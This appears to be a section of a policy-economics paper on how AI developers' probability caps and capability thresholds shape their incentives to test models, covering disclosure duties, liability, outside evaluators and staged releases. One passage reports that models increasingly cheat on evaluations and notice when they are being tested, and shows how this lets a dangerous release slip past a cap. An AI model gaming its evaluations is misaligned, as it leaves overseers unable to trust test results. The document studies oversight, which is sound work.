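A company can also keep measuring a capability but change what happens when a model reaches it. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set a threshold that would automatically trigger stricter safeguards if a model could copy itself and survive without human help. In October 2024 the company replaced the threshold with a "checkpoint" that would trigger only more tests and faster preparation. It said it had changed the rule because it had come to believe that these abilities, at the level first specified, didn't require the stricter safeguards.

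The promise to pause changed more fundamentally. As GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In February 2026 it separated the steps it would take regardless of what other companies did from the more demanding ones it recommended to the whole industry. It argued that if one careful company paused, the least careful ones could set the pace and make the world less safe. It still promises to delay in some cases, for example if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

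This resembles time inconsistency because a promise that seemed best in 2023 no longer seemed best as the time to keep it approached. But a probability cap can reverse a plan even when there is only one developer and everything goes as it foresaw, whereas Anthropic's argument depends on what competitors do. The company also dropped the promise before the situation it feared had arisen. A promise to pause might be worth more before competitors have chosen, when it could still persuade them to do the same. Replacing the capability threshold with a probability cap would not remove that problem.

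None of these sequences contains a clear case of the reversal in the release example. Companies don't publish their plans in enough detail for an outsider to identify one. The outsider would need to know that a company had considered a particular test result in advance, planned to release the model even after that result, and then changed course because it reapplied the same rule.

### How far the results about caps carry over

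The result about unwelcome information carries over most directly. Let p be the probability, on current evidence, that a model has a dangerous capability, and suppose that a company may release the model fully only if p is at most α. As in the release example, full release brings a benefit of 10 and limited release brings 6. A free test that reveals for certain whether the model has the capability then has the following value:

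−4p if p ≤ α

4(1 − p) if p > α

As with the flood pumps, the test can only remove an option if the probability beforehand is below the limit, and can only add one if it is above. A company that must rule out the capability has a low α, and one that restricts a model only after finding the capability more likely than not has an α of 50%. The table compares the test's value under these two standards, with an α of 10% for the first.

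| Chance that the model has the capability | Company must rule it out (α = 10%) | Company must find it more likely than not (α = 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | −0.32 | −0.32 |
| 12% | 3.52 | −0.48 |
| 60% | 1.60 | 1.60 |

At 12%, the same test is valuable under the first standard and harmful under the second, by the company's own measure of benefit. Capability thresholds can therefore give a company a reason to avoid a test, depending on who has to prove what. As with a cap, these figures leave out the harm the test helps prevent.

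The loss may be smaller than under a probability cap, because crossing a capability threshold usually leads to stronger safeguards instead of a ban. If safeguards reduced the benefit of release only from 10 to 9.5, the company would lose 0.04 by testing at a p of 8%, instead of 0.32. OpenAI still released Astra, although it had to delay the model and pay for monitoring. OpenAI also acknowledged that its access limits would prevent some legitimate work on fixing security flaws (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). But if no available safeguard is good enough, a threshold can rule out release as firmly as a cap.

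The result about time inconsistency applies less well to the companies' thresholds. Plans reverse when a developer moves from a cap on the whole plan to a cap on each result, but the companies' thresholds never average over possible results. If a test shows that a model is Critical, OpenAI can't cite the earlier chance of a reassuring result. A company that applies such a threshold from the start, and plans for each possible result, has no reason to abandon its plan when a result arrives, though it may be disappointed if it expected an easier release.

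A threshold based on expectations still makes a company's obligations jump at the limit. Suppose a company expects progress to be 1.97 times as fast as before, and a new study is equally likely to raise this figure to 2.17 or lower it to 1.77. The average is still 1.97, but the study has a 50% chance of triggering a threshold of 2 and the costly safeguards that go with it. If a second company is already over the limit, at 2.03, a similar study could bring it back under. Such a study could therefore hurt the first company and help the second, although their forecasts are almost the same.

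## A staged AI release under different versions of the cap

In the release example, the developer starts with an 8% chance that its model is dangerous and can run one perfect test. Real developers start from different probabilities, use imperfect tests, and release one model after another. Adding these differences to the example shows which developers have a reason to avoid testing, and what a regulator could do about it while keeping the cap.

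The other numbers stay the same: benefits of 10 for full release and 6 for limited release, risks of 1% and 0.05% if the model is dangerous, and a cap of 0.1%.

### Just below the cap and just above it

Let p be the developer's prior probability that the model is dangerous. A per-result cap allows full release up to a p of 10%, so a perfect test has the same value as under a capability threshold of 10%. That value is −4p for p up to 10% and 4(1 − p) above it. The test lowers the developer's expected payoff by about 0.40 at a p of 9.9% and raises it by about 3.60 at 10.1%.

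Suppose the test is imperfect and flags 90% of dangerous models and 5% of benign ones. At a p of 8%, the chance of a flag is 0.08 × 0.9 + 0.92 × 0.05, or 11.8%. A flagged model has a 61% chance of being dangerous, so the developer must limit its release and lose 4 units. The test is therefore worth −0.47. Without the false alarms, the chance of a flag is 7.2% and the test is worth −0.29. A perfect test would lose more, 0.32, because the developer could no longer fully release the 10% of dangerous models that the imperfect test misses. A developer that cared only about benefits within the cap would therefore prefer the imperfect test without false alarms to the perfect one.

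The tests that cause the developer the largest losses are almost useless as evidence. If a test flagged every dangerous model and 78% of benign ones, a flag would raise the probability of danger only from 8% to just over 10%. But the flag would come up 80% of the time, and the developer would lose 3.19 on average, ten times as much as with a perfect test.

A developer that starts above the cap wants to test the model, but prefers a weak test to a perfect one. When p is 12%, a perfect test is worth 3.52. A test that never flags a benign model and catches only 19% of dangerous ones is worth 3.91, because almost every model passes and a pass lowers the probability of danger to just below 10%. With this weaker test, the developer fully releases 81% of dangerous models, and the overall risk of catastrophe is 0.098%, compared with 0.006% with a perfect test. The developer could get a similar result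 by running a series of small tests and stopping as soon as the probability of danger fell to 10%.

DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2018), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, found the same tendency among sellers who choose how to test their own goods. They concluded that simple pass-or-fail tests are likely to dominate such a market, and that a planner could improve the information by raising the standard for certification. Raising the standard also works in the release example. If the regulator halved the cap to 0.05%, the developer with a p of 12% would need a test that catches about 62% of dangerous models. But a developer with a p below 5% would still lose by taking any test that could put it over the new cap.

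### What a whole-plan cap permits after bad news

Under a whole-plan cap, the remaining risk allowance after a "dangerous" result is 1.25%, so the developer may still release the model fully. A regulator would find this hard to defend. If it oversaw 100 developers in the same position and eight found their models dangerous, limiting those eight releases would reduce the total benefit by 32 units out of 1,000 and the expected number of catastrophes from 0.08 to 0.004. The regulator could justify allowing full release only if it thought preventing a catastrophe was worth less than 421 units. In that case, it would be odd to have a cap that blocks full release of an untested model with an 11% chance of being dangerous.

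As in the lottery example, the allowance is larger on less likely branches. It is 2.5% when p is 4% and 10% when p is 1%. A developer that had claimed to be very confident in its model would therefore be allowed to take more risk once the test proved the developer wrong. The regulator would have to check how confident the developer had reason to be before the test, which is harder than checking the test result.

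A regulator could keep the whole-plan cap and add a looser limit, such as 0.5%, for each test result. This would prevent full release of a model known to be dangerous, but it would also bring back the loss of 0.32, because the developer could again avoid a restriction by not testing.

### A price on catastrophe

Cost-risk analysis would replace the cap with a price calibrated to it. At a p of 8% the cap isn't binding, so many prices would lead to the same choice. The natural place to calibrate is a p of 10%, where the cap begins to rule out full release. If L is the price of a catastrophe, full and limited release are equally good at that point when

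4 = 10% × (1% − 0.05%) × L

which gives an L of about 4,210. The table compares three tests at a p of 8%.

| Test | Chance of a flag | Value under a per-result cap | Value under a whole-plan cap | Value at a price of 4,210 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 8% | −0.32 | 0 | 2.88 |
| Catches 90%, no false alarms | 7.2% | −0.29 | 0 | 2.59 |
| Catches 90%, 5% false alarms | 11.8% | −0.47 | 0 | 2.41 |

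With the price, every test has positive value, and the perfect test is worth the most. The perfect test has positive value at any price L above 421. Between 421 and 5,263, it is worth 0.00076L − 0.32. Above 5,263, the developer would choose limited release without a test, and the test is worth 3.68. Below 421, the developer would release even a dangerous model fully, so the test is worth nothing.

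Whether 421 is a high price depends on the units and on what counts as a catastrophe. If one unit is a billion dollars, the price has to exceed $421 billion before a test is worth having. A global disaster could easily cost more, but California's SB 53 counts damage of just over a billion dollars as catastrophic. A cap of 0.1% would be very strict for an event of that size, since it would imply a price of $4.2 trillion.

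A price is also hard to impose on someone else. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a developer that may release an AI system in two stages and learn from the first. It shows that charging the developer for the harm its system causes leads to the best decisions if the developer and the regulator agree about the risks. If the developer is more optimistic, the charge is too weak. In the release example, a developer that thought the chances of catastrophe were less than a tenth of the regulator's estimates would expect to pay less than 4 units extra for fully releasing a dangerous model, and would release it.

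Charging for expected harm instead would require the regulator to know each developer's beliefs, and developers would have a reason to misreport them. Bankruptcy also weakens the charge, because a company with assets of 400 units can't lose more than 400, which is less than the 421 needed to change its decision.

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose a limit on quantity. The regulator either permits full release or first restricts the system to a test group of a certain size, then approves or withdraws it based on the results. In their model, this gives the best outcome without anyone needing to know what the developer believes. The regulator derives the limits from its own estimates of benefit and harm, so the limits are based on a price, even though the developer never pays it.

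The developer in Guerreiro and colleagues' model has no probability cap, and it always gains from information. It tends to test on too many people because it ignores most of the harm that a trial can do to the public. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing, the restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as an example of a company limiting a release to learn. If a release can't be reversed, though, there is no later decision for the first stage to inform, and the regulator can only permit or forbid the release.

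### Twelve releases, or one release in ten steps

Like the companies' thresholds, a cap that applies to each release separately doesn't limit the total risk. Twelve independent releases at 0.1% each carry a total risk of about 1.2%. The total could be lower if the models shared flaws that made catastrophes tend to occur together, but it can't be higher than 1.2%.

A developer can easily exploit this by staging its release. Suppose it knows its model is dangerous and releases it to a tenth of its users at a time, with each step adding a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. Each step is within the cap, but all ten together carry a risk of about 1%, the same as the full release that the cap forbids. To limit staged releases, a regulator has to count all the steps together.

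The regulator could instead give the developer one allowance of 0.1% for all twelve models. If each has an 8% chance of being dangerous and the developer can't test them, twelve limited releases use 0.048 percentage points. Upgrading one to a full release would use another 0.076, more than the 0.052 remaining. The developer therefore has to limit all twelve, for a total benefit of 72. With perfect tests, it can fully release the benign models and limit the dangerous ones. This also uses 0.048 points, but the expected benefit is 116. The tests therefore add at least 44 units, whereas under twelve separate per-result caps they would reduce the expected benefit by 3.84.

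Tests become valuable under a small shared allowance because fully releasing every model untested would exceed it. If the allowance were 1.2%, the sum of the twelve separate caps, the developer could fully release all twelve models untested at a total risk of about 0.96%, and would again gain nothing from testing.

A larger allowance would also let a developer fully release one model known to be dangerous, as any whole-plan cap would. If releases share an allowance, a developer that uses it up early can't release any later model that carries risk, however useful. If several companies drew on the same allowance, each would have a reason to use it before the others did.

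### Sellers who would rather not know

Since the 1980s, economists have studied a related problem in which a seller must disclose whatever it learns about its product. Matthews and Postlewaite (1984) gave an early analysis in *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*, published as a journal article in 1985. In *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin (2010) draw the lesson from this work that a duty to disclose may lead sellers to collect less information. For example, a drug company might run fewer studies of side effects if it had to publish everything they found.

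For example, suppose a product is equally likely to be safe, and worth 100 to buyers, or unsafe, and worth 20. Buyers will pay 60 for it untested. If the seller must disclose its test results, it will charge 100 half the time and 20 the other half, which also averages 60, so even a tiny testing fee would deter it from testing. If the seller may withhold the results, it can announce good ones and conceal bad ones by passing as a seller that hasn't tested, so it gains from testing.

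Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, analyse this trade-off for firms that pay different amounts to learn how harmful their products are. Firms value the information more when disclosure is voluntary, because they can hide bad news and because a firm that has learned nothing earns less when buyers suspect it is hiding something. Voluntary disclosure can therefore lead to more testing and more good news reaching buyers, while mandatory disclosure gives buyers the bad news too. Polinsky and Shavell show that either can be better for society.

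In a 1994 model by Shavell, mandatory disclosure led to the ideal amount of investigation. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017) shows that this no longer holds if sellers know more than buyers before any investigation. AI developers usually do know more about their models than outsiders, so Shavell's result is a weak basis for relying on disclosure alone.

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a duty to disclose lowers the value of information but leaves it positive, because a firm can charge more after good news and adjust its price after bad news. If demand is linear, the information is worth exactly half as much to the firm as to society. Under a per-result cap, by contrast, a developer at 8% gains nothing from good news, so even a free test has negative value.

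### Telling the cap's effect from other causes

A developer might avoid tests for reasons unrelated to a cap. Testing takes time, and a competitor may release its model first. A court might also punish a company more severely for a danger it knew about. Polinsky and Shavell note that failure to disclose risks has been an issue in lawsuits over drugs, medical devices, cars and tobacco.

The following table shows the value of a perfect test to a developer that counts only its own benefits and penalties. The middle column has no cap, but the developer must pay 100 units if a catastrophe occurs after a test has revealed the danger. The last column has neither a cap nor a penalty, and the delay costs 0.5.

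| Chance that the model is dangerous | Per-result cap | Penalty for known dangers | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.20 | −0.05 | −0.50 |
| 9% | −0.36 | −0.09 | −0.50 |
| 11% | 3.56 | −0.11 | −0.50 |
| 50% | 2.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Only the cap produces a jump at 10%. If developers tested much less just below a threshold than just above it, the threshold would probably be the cause. If they tested too little on both sides, liability or competition would be a better explanation, and replacing the cap with a price would not solve the problem.

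Under strict liability, a firm pays for all the harm its product causes, whether or not it knew of the risk. Polinsky and Shavell find that firms then gain from learning about the risk, and that a duty to disclose it makes no difference. Strict liability is the legal counterpart of a price on catastrophe, and it fails in the same way if the firm can't pay. Under a negligence rule, their results are the same as with no liability, because firms take the required care and don't expect to pay.

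Evidence about AI companies mostly concerns competition and weak tests. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports the argument that investors and suppliers of computing power won't tolerate safety commitments that reduce returns. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models testing as estimating a lower bound on what AI systems can do, and warns that races between developers can leave testing underdeveloped or open to perverse incentives. A former OpenAI employee argues in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that companies underestimate risks because they rarely test versions trained to show how far a dangerous ability can go. Only OpenAI had promised to test such versions, and there was little evidence that it was doing so.

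None of this evidence isolates the effect of a threshold. A company might skip these tests because they are expensive, because it doesn't think they are useful, or because it fears the result. Two cases already described suggest that a threshold doesn't always discourage scrutiny. OpenAI kept testing GPT-6 Astra after saying that it might be over the Critical threshold, and Anthropic let METR examine internal evidence about the pace of its research when that pace was close to the company's threshold. Both companies had public commitments and outsiders watching them, so their conduct is weak evidence of what a developer would do in private.

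### Remedies that leave the cap alone

The most direct remedy, which can leave the cap at 0.1%, is to forbid full release of any model that hasn't passed a test. A developer at 8% can then expect a benefit of 6 without the test and 9.68 with a perfect one, so the test is worth 3.68 and the developer has its own reason to take it.

The regulator must also specify the test, or the developer will choose one that it is almost certain to pass. But required tests can be narrow, as Polinsky and Shavell show with two examples. American bicycle makers have to test their brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers have to expose a mattress to a flame for 30 minutes, but they don't have to test for longer or check whether the smoke is toxic. A regulator that knows less than the developer about where an AI model might be dangerous may set equally narrow tests.

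AI models can also behave differently when someone is testing them. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly cheat on evaluations and notice when they are being evaluated (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Suppose a developer puts p at 20% and believes its test catches 90% of dangerous models, with no false alarms. If the model passes, the developer puts the chance of danger at 2.4% and releases the model fully. If the test in fact catches only 30% of dangerous models, the chance is 14.9% and the release breaks the cap without anyone realising.

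#### Outside evaluators

Independent evaluators could prevent a developer from picking an easy test or stopping at a convenient moment. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with such evaluators, but that people question both the science and the evaluators' independence. One reason for doubt, according to *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), is that evaluators have an incentive to make their tests less rigorous if companies prefer to work with those whose tests are easier. The paper suggests that governments and philanthropists support independent work on evaluations as a check.

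Dranove and Jin describe the same conflict in other industries. Bond issuers choose and pay the agencies that rate them, and a garage that inspects cars for emissions can attract customers by passing cars that should fail. Competition between evaluators can worsen the conflict, because a seller can hire several and publish only the best result. If a developer hired three evaluators, each with an independent 90% chance of catching a dangerous model, at least one would pass it 27% of the time, compared with 10% for a single evaluator. A regulator could prevent this by assigning the evaluator or requiring the developer to report every evaluation it commissions. It could also check the evaluators, as many American motor vehicle departments do by testing emissions inspectors anonymously.

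Competitors might do some of the testing. Plambeck and Taylor (2015) found that firms have a reason to expose rivals' violations of safety standards, and that a regulator's own tests can crowd out this effort and even weaken compliance. Relying on competitors works well in industries with a moderate number of strong brands. AI may be such an industry, but competitors can usually test a model only after its release, which is too late to prevent some catastrophes.

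#### Disclosure

A duty to disclose results does little good on its own, because a developer below the cap can comply by not testing and so having nothing to disclose. Polinsky and Shavell point out that if a government could perfectly control how much firms investigate, requiring disclosure would not discourage them from investigating. A disclosure duty therefore works best alongside required tests.

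*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) proposes that companies report what a model can do both before and after they add safeguards. Companies and outside evaluators often test only one of the two. Testing only with safeguards leaves out what would happen if someone got past them, and how well the safeguards work can't be judged from tests without them. A regulator needs both kinds of test to estimate the 1% and 0.05% in the release example.

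Disclosure also depends on enforcement. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a complaint by the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control.

#### Rules fixed before the results

A developer could state in advance which tests it will run, when it will stop testing, and what it will do after each result. Many companies already do some of this. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that companies' published policies typically include capability thresholds, safeguards, and conditions for halting deployment.

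Fixing the amount of testing in advance stops a developer from running small tests until the probability falls below 10%. Fixing the response in advance makes it harder to redefine a threshold after a model crosses it, and also avoids wasted preparation. If a developer spends 1 unit getting ready for full release and another 0.5 undoing the work after a "dangerous" result, it would be better off preparing for both results from the start.

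Under these rules, however, a developer at 8% still loses 0.32 by taking the test. Fixed rules prevent surprises and manipulation but not avoidance, so a regulator worried about all three also needs to require tests.

### The case for keeping a per-result cap

If testing is required, a per-result cap reduces the developer's expected benefit in the release example by 3.2% and the risk of catastrophe by 95%. Most of the cap's problems arise because the developer can choose not to test. A regulator can require testing more easily than it can set a price on catastrophe that companies, governments and the public would all accept.

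A per-result cap is also easier to enforce than the alternatives. An inspector needs to know only the current evidence and decision. Under a whole-plan cap, the inspector would also need to know what the developer believed before the test and what it would have done after other results. A price works poorly on developers that are too optimistic or couldn't pay it. Guerreiro and colleagues prefer limits to taxes for similar reasons, although the limits they favour change with the expected benefits, unlike a fixed cap.

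The strongest argument against the cap is that required tests don't fix all its faults. As in the example with broad release and a fallback, learning can lead a developer with a per-result cap to take more risk for less benefit, and forcing it to test would then make things worse. And because a cap ignores differences in risk below the limit, a developer with a p of 9% that could halve it by giving up 0.1 units of benefit would not do so, even though this would prevent catastrophes for about 222 units of benefit each.

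A regulator could deal with much of this by charging for risk below the cap as well as forbidding risk above it. The charge would not have to match the cap's implied price of 4,210, because anything above 421 units per catastrophe would give the developer at 8% a reason to want the test. The cap would still limit the damage if the charge were too low.
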